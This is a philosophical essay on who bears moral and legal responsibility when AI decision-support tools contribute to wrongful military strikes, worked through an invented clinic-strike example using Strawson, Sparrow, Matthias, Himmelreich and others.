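# Responsibility for AI-assisted killing when no one feels its weight

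## The question, and an example strike to test it on

Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to search drone video, satellite images and other intelligence for things to attack. The software proposes a target, people check and approve it, and other people carry out the strike. This sequence of people, offices and software is a force's decision chain. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an American raid in Syria in 2019 during which software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in the attack.

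Sometimes a chain like this kills people whom nobody had good reason to kill. It is then hard to work out who is responsible, because each person did only a small part. Possibly none of them has any felt burden, the sense, before or after a killing, that it is one's own doing and morally serious. Some philosophers think such deaths can fall into a responsibility gap, a situation in which someone should be responsible for a harm but no one can fairly be held responsible. The dispute matters equally to an investigator who must judge a past death and to whoever arranges the next chain and wants someone to answer for what it does.

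### An invented strike

The following strike and all its figures are invented. An AI tool nominates 200 sites for attack in one day. Ten of them are not military targets. One analyst checks the nominations and has 60 seconds for each, or three hours and twenty minutes in total. The analyst removes five of the ten errors and passes the other 195 sites. A military lawyer has already cleared categories of target, such as weapons stores, and does not review individual sites. A commander approves the sites in lists of 20. A crew receives the coordinates and fires.

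One of the five missed errors is a clinic, and 14 civilians die there. Everyone in the chain followed procedure. No one reports guilt.

The tool is wrong about one site in 20, and the analyst's check lowers the rate to one in 39. If the errors fall at random, a full list of 20 has roughly a 42 percent chance of containing at least one. Any single list the commander sees is therefore probably free of errors, but over the day's ten lists (the last of them short) the commander approves five sites that should not be there. The example leaves open whether anyone had told the commander the error rate, which an investigator would want to know.

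Lawyers argue over very similar cases. In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) begin with software that flags a building in a busy neighbourhood as a weapons store. Missiles hit it within minutes, and it turns out to have been a shelter for displaced families. Scharf and Bazzy ask whether criminal responsibility lies with the programmers, the procurement officers, the operators, the battlefield commanders or the commanders' superiors. In the clinic strike, too, somebody bought the tool and somebody decided that 60 seconds was enough.

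### Decision support and autonomous weapons

The tool in the example is a decision-support system, software that proposes or ranks options, such as targets, and leaves the formal decision to a person. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains that such a weapon applies force when its sensors register heat, shape, movement or a radar signal that matches a general target profile. The user therefore cannot decide in advance who or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where. Mines work this way, and so do some far more sophisticated weapons. The ICRC excludes decision-support systems from the paper's scope.

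A decision-support system may describe a situation, predict what will happen next or recommend an action. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, distinguish these systems from autonomous weapons mainly by what happens to their output. An autonomous weapon carries out a targeting decision that people made earlier in general terms ("vehicles of this type"), whereas a decision-support system gives information to a person who makes the particular decision. A false identification by an autonomous weapon can therefore kill directly, but one by a decision-support system kills only if someone accepts it and acts on it. The clinic's nomination as a target caused no harm until the analyst passed it, the commander approved it and the crew fired.

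With decision support, a person approves every strike, and the ICRC's 2025 submission to the United Nations puts the obligation to comply with the law on the humans who use a system, not on the system. This makes decision support look like the easy case, but a rule that people must answer for a strike does not show that any of them was in a position to decide it.

Time is one reason for doubt, because sixty seconds may not be long enough to question a file, even if it is long enough to read one. Haste also increases automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Blanchard and Bruun warn that an operator can end up passively approving recommendations, and that the force is then in effect using its decision-support system as an autonomous weapon. They show that the boundary between decision support and autonomous weapons is loose even for hardware, using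 the example of the American Patriot missile system. It has a manual mode, in which a person decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, treats automation as a scale, from options that a human can accept or reject to action without human authorisation. It also notes that time pressure can make oversight "more formal than meaningful in practice". In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to secure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

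The tool also determines what people look at. Nobody in the invented chain went looking for that building. The analyst checked whether anything was wrong with the next file but never had to consider what to attack, and the commander chose among sites that had come through the same filter. Blanchard and Bruun say that any system that ranks targets influences which potential targets its user sees and concentrates on.

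The clinic strike also differs from a strike by an autonomous weapon, where the puzzle is that no human picked the target. Here many people made choices, but each choice covered very little: a minute's look, a category, a list or a set of coordinates. It may be hard, too, to reconstruct why the software nominated the clinic. Dorsey and Bo (2025) observe in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that AI decision support has been studied less than autonomous weapons.

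### What "responsible" can mean

Two people can agree on every fact about the clinic and still disagree about whether the analyst is responsible, because they mean different things by "responsible". In *Responsibility From the Margins* (2015), Shoemaker distinguishes attributability, answerability and accountability, and the roles in the example help show how these differ.

A person is responsible for an act in the sense of attributability when the act expresses their own judgement or character. Suppose the analyst saw an ambulance by the door in the image and approved the site anyway, because the analyst cared little about civilian deaths there. The approval would then reveal something about the analyst. Now suppose the image showed an ordinary roof and the analyst looked as hard as anyone can in 60 seconds. In that case, the approval would reveal little except the effect of the time limit.

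An agent is answerable for an act when it is proper to ask the agent for reasons. It makes sense to ask the lawyer why they cleared weapons stores as a category when they could have insisted on a separate review of every site near housing. Talbert's 2016 review of *Responsibility from the Margins* points out that this comparison is essential to Shoemaker's idea of answerability, which requires that a person be able to weigh the alternative. Asking does not presume fault, since the lawyer may have an excellent answer. The lawyer can also be answerable without having thought the matter through at the time. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2012), Smith holds that people are answerable even for many unintentional omissions, and for what they do and do not notice, because these generally reflect what they consider important.

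To be accountable is to be properly open to blame or sanction. Accountability requires more than attributability because blame can hurt the person who receives it and therefore raises questions of fairness, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* explains. Here, those questions would include whether the commander could have known that wrong sites were being approved, and whether anyone in that post had the power to slow the pace of approvals. If the answer to both is yes, the next question would be whether approving 20 sites at a time showed too little regard for the people living around them.

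A person can be responsible in one of these three senses but not in another. Talbert notes that, on Shoemaker's view, someone may be accountable for a whim that shows disregard for another person even if it doesn't reflect their settled character. Smith rejects the division and holds that answerability is the only kind of responsibility, with harsher responses appropriate to more serious failures. Whoever is right, an investigator can keep the questions separate because they call for different facts: what the analyst saw and cared about, what reasons the lawyer had, and what the commander could have known and changed.

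Legal liability depends on whether a person's conduct meets the conditions of a legal rule, which can be narrower or wider than those for moral responsibility. The conditions for war crimes are narrower. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a paper on autonomous weapon systems (AWS), points out that accidents involving military AI fall outside the definitions of war crimes when the humans had neither intent nor knowledge. A crew that fired in good faith on coordinates from headquarters might therefore have committed no war crime, but one could still ask the crew why nobody queried the target. Strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, would be wider, because it could make a person liable who had done nothing blameworthy. Some commentators propose it for AI-assisted strikes, though Scharf and Bazzy argue against them.

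The finding that everyone followed procedure matters for discipline and perhaps for criminal law, but it doesn't settle the moral questions. Schwarz (2026) complains in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* that the debate about "responsible AI" has drifted towards legal compliance, although not everything lawful is ethical.

### What the missing guilt might mean

No one in the chain reports guilt. People do not always report guilt they feel, and some feel it only years later, but suppose that in this case there is none to report. People draw three different conclusions from its absence.

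One answer, which I'll call the no-responsibility claim, is that no one is responsible. Its appeal comes from the philosopher P. F. Strawson's idea that holding people responsible is closely tied to reactive attitudes, the feelings such as resentment, indignation and guilt with which people respond to the good or ill will shown in conduct. If blame is made of such feelings, it might seem that no one can be blamed for a killing that stirs none of them in the people who did it. But anyone who makes this claim has to deal with the difference between having an emotion and its being fitting. An emotion is fitting when its object merits it, whether or not anyone has the emotion. Fear of a rotten bridge is fitting if the bridge is dangerous, even if everyone crosses it without fear. In the same way, guilt might be fitting for the commander even if the commander feels none.

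According to the evidence claim, the missing guilt may be a sign that nobody in the chain weighed the decision, because someone who really weighs whether to bomb a particular building will usually find the decision grave. Unlike the no-responsibility claim, investigators can check this one against records of how long each list stayed open on the commander's screen, how often anyone took a site off, and whether anyone asked for a second image.

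According to the brake claim, the felt burden makes people careful, and taking it away leads to more wrongful deaths. The burden is supposed to produce restraint, meaning that people hold back from killing that is unlawful, mistaken or unnecessary. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports pessimists' worry that the more soldiers can blame their technology when things go wrong, the less incentive they have to make sure things go right. The brake claim is about cause and effect, so one strike could not establish it.

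Writers on the subject often move between these claims without distinguishing them. Small changes to the example show that each could be true while the other two are false.

Suppose the analyst, the lawyer and the commander all thought hard about what they were doing and got it wrong, and that colleagues who felt intense guilt would have approved the same 195 sites. Then the three's lack of guilt doesn't show a lack of judgement, and no safeguard has failed. It could still be true that no one is responsible, if the right account of blame requires the person blamed to have some feeling.

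Or suppose the commander approved every list without reading it, and felt nothing for that reason. Then the evidence claim is true, but the brake claim may still be false, because an anguished commander with the same lists and no better images might have approved the same sites. The no-responsibility claim may also be false, because one can demand reasons for the commander's failure to read a list of people's homes and workplaces before approving their destruction.

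To test the brake claim alone, imagine a calm commander who reads every entry, considers the risk to the neighbours and accepts it. The commander used their own judgement, so there is someone to hold responsible. But a colleague who felt the weight of the decision would have sent the clinic's file back for another look, and 14 people would have lived.

An assessor should take the claims in this order:

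1. The no-responsibility claim. If it is true, nothing that the investigation finds out about the analyst or the commander could justify blaming them, and the search has to move to the armed force or the state. It is a question for argument, and no computer log will settle it.
2. The evidence claim. This needs the facts of the particular strike, taken role by role, since the analyst may have exercised judgement where the commander did not. Missing guilt gives a reason to open the logs, which may then bear it out or contradict it.
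3. The brake claim. It needs evidence from many decisions, made with and without the felt burden, and its main use is in arranging the next chain. Whichever way that evidence falls, it leaves open who is responsible for the clinic.

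## Looking for a responsible person in the chain

One can doubt that anybody is responsible for the clinic without mentioning guilt. The best-known argument for a responsibility gap depends on what the people involved could control and know. Matthias (2004) made it about machines that learn in *The responsibility gap*, and Sparrow (2007) extended it to weapons in *Killer Robots*. Both focused mainly on machines that act without a person's approval, so the argument needs testing on those machines before anyone applies it to a chain in which people approve every strike.

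### The argument from control and knowledge

Matthias begins with a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. We would not hold the technician responsible, because they could neither see the hole nor steer around it in time. Matthias then imagines a vehicle that steers itself and learns by storing images of the terrain it has crossed, each with an estimate of how hard the crossing was. If this vehicle falls into a hole, the operator did not steer it there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and correctly implemented, and that the vehicle relied on data it had gathered on Mars.

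A neural network stores what it learns across the strengths of many connections, so an engineer can test how the system behaves but cannot look up what it has learned. A machine that keeps learning while in use does so by trial and error, which makes some errors unavoidable.

In Sparrow's case, an aircraft under the direction of an advanced AI deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. There was no targeting error. The system had reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much, but they don't justify the attack, and a human who did the same would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks whom to charge instead. Put together with Matthias's conditions, the argument runs as follows:

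1. A war is just only if there is someone whom one can fairly hold responsible for the deaths it causes, civilian deaths above all.
2. It is fair to hold a person responsible for a death only if that person had enough control over what caused it and knew, or could have known, the facts that mattered.
3. The programmers of an autonomous weapon fail this test, because the weapon can make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged.
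4. The commander who sends it out also fails, because the weapon chooses the targets.
5. The weapon itself is no candidate, since (Sparrow argues) nobody could punish it.
6. There is no better candidate.
7. Such weapons will therefore cause deaths for which nobody is responsible, and it is wrong to use them.

Matthias would not take the last step. He thinks society cannot do without learning machines and has to find a way to deal with the gap.

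The argument depends mainly on premise 2, whose two conditions can excuse people separately. The technician might have seen the hole but been unable to brake, or had perfect brakes but not seen the hole. Both conditions also depend on what the person is supposed to have controlled or known. Sparrow's commander doesn't know that the aircraft will bomb this column, but may well know that it will sometimes bomb people it shouldn't. Matthias dismisses such statistical knowledge in a footnote. He says that even if 97 percent of elevators run within 1 percent of their best performance, this doesn't guarantee against error and so doesn't usefully answer the question of responsibility. Sparrow gives it more weight. A commander who fires artillery is responsible for the shells that land off target, and Sparrow would say the same about a weapon that was merely unpredictable. He thinks a weapon that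 really chooses its own targets is different, and compares its programmers to the parents of children who have left their care.

### Testing the replies

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, denies premise 4. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if there is an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome occurs when the commander gives the order and doesn't occur otherwise. Suppose a commander sends an autonomous aircraft to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. The commander doesn't control whether it bombs a particular convoy, because in a slightly different situation it would have picked another target or none. But the commander does control whether there is a weapon in the region that may bomb something, which Himmelreich calls a probabilistic outcome. He compares the commander to a killer who starts a machine that will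 kill one of two captives at random, and who isn't excused by having no control over which captive dies.

Himmelreich accepts the awkward consequence that the commander is responsible for taking the risk but not, strictly, for the bombing of that convoy. To avoid it, one would have to say either that responsibility doesn't require control or that the commander did control that particular bombing. Himmelreich notes that other philosophers have defended each of these views.

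This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that commanders of autonomous weapons control nothing, but it does little to establish blame. A careful commander who deploys such a weapon controls whether it may hit something just as much as a reckless one does. The killer is easy to judge because he knows that one captive will die. Himmelreich deliberately sets the knowledge condition aside, but a commander's blame depends on how large the risk was and whether the commander knew, or should have known, its size.

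In *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, Robillard argues that an autonomous weapon either is an agent in the morally relevant sense or isn't. If it is, it bears responsibility itself and may have rights. If it isn't, only human choices are at issue, and people are responsible to the extent that they knew or should have known what harm they were contributing to and could have done otherwise. A harm that nobody could have foreseen is an accident, like the unforeseeable failure of any other equipment. Robillard cites Susanne Burri for a similar view.

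Sparrow would answer that child soldiers fall between tools and full agents. They act independently enough that their commanders don't fully control them, yet they are not morally responsible for what they do. I doubt this example helps Sparrow. If an officer armed children and sent them into a village, few people would excuse the officer because the children chose whom to shoot. We blame the officer for using children at all, whether or not they shoot anyone, but the lack of control over each shot seems to be another reason for blame.

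A better objection to Robillard is that people who believe in the gap, as Oimann (2023) points out in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (lethal autonomous weapon systems), mean only that no individual user is morally responsible, looking back, for what the weapon did. A designer may be responsible for a bad design without being responsible for a particular use of it, so finding a human who did something wrong doesn't always close the gap. Foresight could connect the earlier decision to the later harm. Miller (2025), in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, holds that politicians and commanders are morally responsible for the unjust harm that results when they deploy a weapon whose effects they know, or should know, are unpredictable. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility.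 This seems right, but it leaves open what people should have known when the risk is small for each target but adds up to a large one over a day.

In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman appeals to military practice, in which commanders have always answered for people whose actions they didn't fully control. His main example is Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who took part in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl and killed her parents and sister. The army had enlisted Green despite a criminal record. At a mental health screening before the murders, he mentioned four times that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and his leaders still kept him on duty. Schieman concludes that a commander's competence matters morally, as well as knowledge and intentions. Those who delegate killing to a machine that lacks moral understanding must therefore meet higher standards of foresight and competence.

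The Green case shows that blame can reach superiors for a crime they never ordered. But Schieman says that the blame due to Green is more or less independent of the blame due to his leaders. If so, putting a machine in Green's place would leave the leaders about as blameworthy as before, and nobody would bear Green's own share, which is by far the largest. Schieman could reply that a machine without malice has no such share to reassign, but Sparrow would call that the responsibility gap. A practical assessor can learn more from the warnings in the case. Green's leaders had glaring ones, whereas the warning about a targeting tool is likely to be an error rate, which leaders will have only if somebody has measured it.

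Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that some deaths may be nobody's fault and argue that this can be tolerable. They compare the case to a bridge, Oimann explains. Engineers must design it to a standard of reliability, contractors must meet that standard, and drivers must respect the weight limit. If one of them fails and the bridge falls as a result, that person is responsible, but if it falls in a storm so rare that the standard reasonably left it out, possibly nobody is. For weapons, the condition Simpson gives in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making* is that the risk to non-combatants must be lower than a force without the system would pose, and as low as is technologically feasible.

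Whether the clinic's chain meets that condition depends on whether one counts errors per strike or per day. One approved site in 39 is wrong. Suppose that the same headquarters, before it had the tool, found 20 sites a day by hand and got one of them wrong. The tool has then nearly halved the errors per strike but raised wrong strikes from one a day to five. People who live near the targets have reason to care about the daily number. The comparison with a bridge is also too favorable, because the clinic's patients, unlike people who cross a bridge, got no benefit from the tool.

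Peter Königs asked in 2022 why responsibility gaps should concern anyone, even if they occur. Oimann reports Patrick Taylor Smith's related point that wars fought by human soldiers already routinely produce deaths for which no one is accountable. Sparrow gives two reasons for concern. The first is that killing people without anyone being responsible treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. The second is that nobody can prosecute war criminals who can't be identified. However, Sparrow concedes that accidents happen in war and objects only to means of fighting that typically leave no one responsible, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. We may have to live with a single death for which nobody is to blame, but five such wrong strikes every day would be the kind of practice Sparrow condemns.

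Some relatives may want an explanation, while others may want someone punished, which is the demand behind what John Danaher calls the retribution gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four gaps. In the clinic strike, there would be a culpability gap if no one deserved blame, and a moral accountability gap if the analyst and the commander could not explain, even to themselves, why they had attacked that building. There would be a public accountability gap if officials could not give a court or parliament a proper account. An active responsibility gap would exist before the strike if the people who built and used the tool didn't recognise their duty to prevent such harm or weren't able to act on it. A thorough public inquiry might close the public accountability gap without finding anyone to blame.

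### What changes when a person approves

Premise 4 is false in the case of the clinic, because the crew would not have fired if the commander had refused that list. On Himmelreich's definition, the commander controlled the bombing of that particular building. That is more control than the commander of a patrolling aircraft has. But the commander did not know the building was a clinic. Decision support therefore removes much of the problem about control but leaves the problem about knowledge.

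Sparrow accepts that human approval would avoid his dilemma in the short to medium term, but he thinks a version of it returns when people rely crucially on information from an AI. His example is a fighter pilot whose display turns radar data into icons for friend and foe. If the pilot fires because an icon is wrong, it isn't obvious that the pilot is responsible.

Simpson goes further with the example of a ship's defensive gun that must engage 1,000 incoming threats in five seconds, and fires only while an operator holds down a button. The operator approves every shot but could hardly be responsible for any particular mistake. Simpson thinks slower decisions can have the same structure. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts thought was bad but that proved decisive. The program estimated that a human had a one in 10,000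 chance of playing it. A commander who receives military advice like that can't assess it on its merits and can rely only on the system's general record. Simpson infers that responsibility shifts towards the people and institutions that authorise and regulate the system, and that a commander who uses it as directed is free of blame, even when its advice is unsurprising.

That last step is too hasty for targeting. If a clinic appears on a list of weapons stores, a person can understand the error and check for it with another image, a map of medical sites or a phone call. When people can check an individual recommendation, the system's overall record gives them less of an excuse. Using the tool "as directed" is also a weak defence for anyone who helped write the directions, including the one that allowed 60 seconds.

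A different worry would remain even if the tool made no errors. In *Owning Decisions*, Zeiser (2024) describes a recruiter, Susan, who uses software to rank job applicants. Susan cares about diversity and specialist skills and is wary of workaholics, but she doesn't fully know how the software weighs experience against education or how it treats a commitment to gender balance. If she follows its ranking, the choice partly reflects values she has never endorsed. Zeiser calls this an attributability gap, which occurs when a decision tool presupposes values that significantly influence the outcome but that the human decision-maker hasn't endorsed as their own.

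A targeting tool has values of this sort built into it. Somebody must decide how much evidence is enough to nominate a building, and a low threshold finds more weapons stores but also nominates more clinics. If the commander sees only a list, the commander approves the strikes, but the trade-off is not attributable to the commander. This is true even if the commander would have chosen the same threshold, because Zeiser requires actual insight into the tool's values. He suggests letting users see and endorse the values, letting them adjust the settings, or restricting the tool to description, though he argues that even purely descriptive systems can undermine attributability.

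Commanders have always relied on staff whose judgements they didn't share or even know about, but a commander can ask an intelligence officer why a site is on the list, and the officer can answer for having put it there. Even where there is an attributability gap, Zeiser allows that someone who relied on an opaque system and cannot justify the result may still deserve blame for negligence. If a commander chooses not to look at the threshold, that decision is also attributable to the commander.

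### Many hands

So far the question has been whether the commander is responsible, but at least four people and a supplier contributed to the clinic strike. When many people contribute to a harm and it is unclear how to allocate responsibility, philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Oimann warns against confusing it with a responsibility gap. In a typical case of many hands, the organisation is responsible although it seems unfair to hold any member responsible, so there is at least one responsible party. Adding more people doesn't by itself create a gap, because responsibility isn't a fixed amount to be divided among them.

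Miller offers an example that resembles the clinic strike. A soldier sees a man digging and reports that he is laying a bomb. A drone films him from several angles, analysts confirm the report, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. Miller holds everyone involved jointly responsible for the killing. But each of them knew what they were doing together and had good evidence that the man was laying a bomb. The people in the clinic strike also acted together, but each saw only a fragment of the information. No one person may ever have had all the information that would have shown the strike to be wrong, which raises the question of who divided it up.

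### Five missed errors a day

Few people would call a single wartime approval reckless when only one in 39 is wrong. But if errors fall at random at this rate, the chance that all 195 sites approved in a day are genuine is about 0.6 percent. In a month of such days, the force would attack about 150 sites that it shouldn't. Whoever set the pace can be almost certain that the force will attack some such sites, even though no one can say in advance that the clinic will be among them.

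In the same invented example, an analyst with two minutes for each site would catch eight of the ten errors. The force could allow that time by using a second analyst or by checking 100 sites a day. With the same 200 nominations, the officer who chose 60 seconds over two minutes therefore chose about five wrong strikes a day over about two. This control is much more definite than control over whether a weapon may hit something. It also answers Matthias's footnote. A statistic guarantees nothing about any particular elevator, but a person whose decision sets the failure rate can be responsible for that rate.

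Whether the officer is to blame depends on what the officer knew and why the officer chose that pace. There is a strong case for blaming an officer who had read the test results and wanted to reach a target of 200 sites. An officer who had never asked for the results is probably negligent, since deciding how long a check should take includes finding out what it misses. If rockets were landing on a city and there was no second analyst, the officer still has to answer for the choice but might be able to justify it. Himmelreich describes a similar case, in which the head of a mountain rescue team orders a risky attempt and both the climber and a ranger die. The head must answer for taking the risk even if it was right to take it.

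More time might not have saved the clinic. Two minutes of checking would have caught three of the five errors that got through, so if all five were equally hard to spot, there was a 60 percent chance of catching the one about the clinic. An investigator can therefore be more confident that the officer is responsible for exposing people to needless risk than that the officer is responsible for these 14 deaths.

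We can blame the person who set the pace without excusing everyone else. A commander who knew the daily figure and kept approving lists took part in the same risk. An analyst who knew that a minute was too short and never said so is less at fault, and one who complained without effect may not be at fault at all.

### Three reviewers and a vote

A force that wanted to be more careful might have three reviewers decide on each site by majority vote. Suppose they vote at the same time and all three approve a strike on the clinic. Each reviewer can truthfully say, "If I had voted no, the strike would have gone ahead anyway."

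*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) makes this precise by defining a person as responsible for a bad outcome if it happens and that person had an option that would have prevented it whatever the others did. Under majority rule no reviewer had such an option, so none is responsible in this sense. This is a responsibility void, a term Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees also use in their work on group decisions. If a single no vote could block the strike, the same votes cast with the same information would make all three reviewers responsible, because each could have prevented it alone.

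Under the majority rule, no reviewer could have prevented the strike alone, but that does not make the reviewers innocent. Each still helped to bring it about, since any two of the votes were enough and each vote belongs to such a pair. Any two reviewers could also have stopped the strike together. Whether there is a responsibility void also depends on how responsibility is defined. Jiang and Naumov report that Braham and van Hees use a weaker test in later work, on which failing to take the action most effective in preventing the outcome counts against a person. Voting no was the most effective thing each reviewer could do, so all three are responsible on that test.

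The order of voting matters as well. Suppose A, B and C vote in that order, each seeing the earlier votes. Once A and B have approved, C cannot change the outcome. Neither A nor B could have been sure of stopping the strike, because later voters could still have approved it. But if B had voted no, C would have had the deciding vote and would have been responsible for approving. So B could have ensured that somebody would be responsible if the strike went ahead, and so could A. Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility, which is responsibility for the fact that nobody is responsible. Their everyday example is a conference paper that nobody reviews because the chair never assigned it to anyone.

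Jiang and Naumov prove that when *n* people each decide once, in a known order, someone is always responsible at some level up to the *n*th, provided that some combination of choices would have avoided the harm. Deciding whether a given number of levels is enough is computationally very hard in general. They also report that Braham and van Hees showed, for one class of committees, that a procedure can avoid both gaps and "fragmentation" of responsibility only if it lets a single person determine the decision.

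The choice of rule affects how many errors get through. Suppose each reviewer independently spots half of them, as the analyst does. Under majority rule, an error passes if at least two of the three reviewers miss it. This happens half the time, so five of the ten still get through, as many as with the analyst alone. Under a veto rule, an error passes only if all three miss it, so on average 1.25 get through. But a veto also lets any one reviewer block a genuine target, and much of its gain disappears if all three are looking at the same misleading image.

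In the actual chain behind the clinic strike, the analyst, the commander and the crew acted one after another, and each could have vetoed the strike by refusing to pass it on. By Jiang and Naumov's definition, then, the chain has no responsibility void. But their definition concerns only people's power and doesn't cover whether they could tell that they ought to use it. If there is a responsibility gap in the clinic strike, it comes from what people were unable to know.

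### Tracing control and knowledge

An investigator can work through the chain in the following way, starting well before the day of the strike.

1. List the decisions that could have prevented the strike or made it less likely. Include the purchase of the tool, its threshold for nominating a site, the time for each check and the rule for combining reviewers' votes.
2. Find out who made each decision and what else they could have done. Keep the power to stop this strike separate from the power to change the error rate, and ignore options that existed only on paper, such as a right to refuse lists that would have cost the commander the post.
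3. Establish what each person knew about the building and about the error rate, and then what a competent person in that job would have found out.
4. Ask what the safer option would have cost, and whether that cost could justify the risk to the people living nearby.
5. Check whether those who approved the strike had seen and accepted the values built into the tool. If they hadn't, find out who chose those values.
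6. If nobody had both the power to prevent the harm and the knowledge to see the need, look for whoever could have put the two together. That person may be responsible for the gap itself.

For the clinic, the first pass might look like this:

| Role | Power | Knowledge to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier and purchasing officer | Could change the tool, or decline to sell or buy it | Test results, and whether they passed them on |
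| Officer who set the pace | Could change the number of errors that got through | Errors missed at 60 seconds and at slower speeds |
| Lawyer | Could insist on separate review near housing | How the force would apply the cleared category |
| Analyst | Could remove the site | What the image showed, and whether a minute was enough to see it |
| Commander | Could refuse the list or ask for another check | The error rate, and the evidence behind each entry |
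| Crew | Could query the coordinates or refuse to fire | Anything visible at the site before firing |

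## Working out how blame depends on feeling

Suppose the investigator fills in that table and finds a strong case against the commander, who knew the error rate and could have refused the list, but approved it without reading it. Neither the commander nor anyone else in the chain feels guilt about the clinic. If the no-responsibility claim is true, the case fails for that reason. The claim draws on P. F. Strawson, who tied blame to feeling, but his account gives it very little support.

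### Resentment and the demand for regard

In *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson (1963) tries to settle a dispute about determinism, roughly the thesis that earlier causes fix everything people do. Those he calls pessimists think that nobody would deserve blame if determinism were true. Optimists answer that blame and punishment would still have a point, because they make people behave better. Strawson sides mostly with the optimists but thinks they leave out something vital. Blaming someone for wronging you is different from managing them, which is what an official does when condemning offenders only to improve their behaviour.

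He looks for the missing part in ordinary injuries. Someone who treads on your hand while trying to help you may hurt you as much as someone who does it out of contempt, but you will resent the second person in a way you won't resent the first. Resentment responds to the quality of a person's will, meaning the good will, ill will or indifference their conduct shows.

A father whose daughter died in the clinic resents what the commander did to her and to him. A stranger who reads about the strike feels indignation on their behalf. The commander would feel guilt after coming to see the strike as they do. All three feelings rest on the same demand, that people show one another reasonable regard. Strawson says that to make this demand is to be prone to such feelings.

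He also thinks that the three belong together in human nature. Anyone who had one of them fully and no trace of the others would be either "a moral idiot or a saint". An investigator can therefore look at how a commander reacted to other deaths. Suppose a commander feels nothing about 14 dead civilians but was furious when another unit's carelessness killed two of the commander's own soldiers. The commander can plainly feel such things, so the more likely explanation is that the commander doesn't extend the demand for regard to the civilians.

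Strawson contrasts this participant stance with an objective one, in which we see a person as something to manage, treat, train or avoid. We can fight or negotiate with someone we see this way, but we can't quarrel or reason with them. We take this stance mainly towards small children and people with serious mental disorders, but we can take it towards anyone for a while. Strawson mentions that we can use it as a refuge from the strain of involvement and as an aid to policy.

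Both stances are useful after the clinic strike. A safety officer must take the objective stance to work out how many analysts the next chain needs, treating the analyst as a filter that catches half of all errors at 60 seconds a file. But an investigator who takes only this stance will never ask whether the analyst cared about the people in the buildings. If a force writes up every wrongful death as a system fault, it treats its staff as equipment, which nobody can resent for a lack of regard.

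### Excuses and exemptions

Strawson divides the pleas that weaken resentment into two groups. Philosophers now call the first group excuses, which include "He didn't know", "He was pushed" and "They left him no alternative". An excuse shows that the injury didn't come from ill will or indifference, so resenting it is out of place. We can still demand regard from the person excused.

The second group, exemptions, changes how we see the person. "He's only a child" and "His mind has been systematically perverted" give us reason to drop the demand itself, at least in part, and take the objective stance. Strawson also includes "He wasn't himself", said of people who act under abnormal strain.

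The analyst's best plea is an excuse. If the image showed an ordinary roof and the force allowed 60 seconds, the analyst didn't know and could hardly have found out. The father who accepts this has no reason to resent the analyst for his daughter's death, but he can still expect the analyst to care that she died. Strawson points out that an injury may consist entirely in the attitude someone displays, as with a deliberate insult. An analyst who heard about the clinic and shrugged would give the father a new reason for resentment, separate from the strike. If the analyst had been on a third shift without sleep, "not himself" would be a serious plea, and the investigator should ask who wrote the roster.

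The commander can also truthfully say, "I didn't know it was a clinic." Ignorance excuses when it is compatible with proper regard for the people at risk, but this commander's ignorance came from not reading the list. For someone whose job is to approve lists, not reading them is the main way to be indifferent to those people. "They left me no alternative" would be a better plea if records show that the last officer to refuse a list lost their post for it. No exemption applies, because the commander was a sane adult on a normal working day.

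Neither group includes the plea "I felt nothing". Strawson comes near it once, when he says we tend to suspend the demand towards someone who is "wholly impervious" to guilt and related feelings and so lacks a moral sense altogether. But he means people who can't feel guilt about anything, and they raise a separate problem. A commander who feels guilty about missing a child's birthday is not one of them. Strawson also discusses offenders who accept punishment as their due, and he denies that "remorseful pangs" always or even commonly accompany this acceptance. On his account, then, people can acknowledge that they did wrong without feeling such pangs.

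### Whether blame creates responsibility

A more general argument for the no-responsibility claim starts with a hypothetical force that stops blaming anyone for strikes that software proposed. After some years, the public stops too. If people are responsible only because others hold them responsible, the force's commander would seem not to be responsible for those strikes.

According to Oimann and Tollon's *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, philosophers before Strawson commonly assumed that whether a person is responsible comes first, and that holding the person responsible is correct only if they are. Oimann and Tollon read Strawson as reversing this order, so that our practices of holding one another responsible determine who is responsible. Theories that follow him are response-dependent, because they explain responsibility through people's responses. On a response-independent theory,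 resentment is at best a good guide to facts that would be the same without it.

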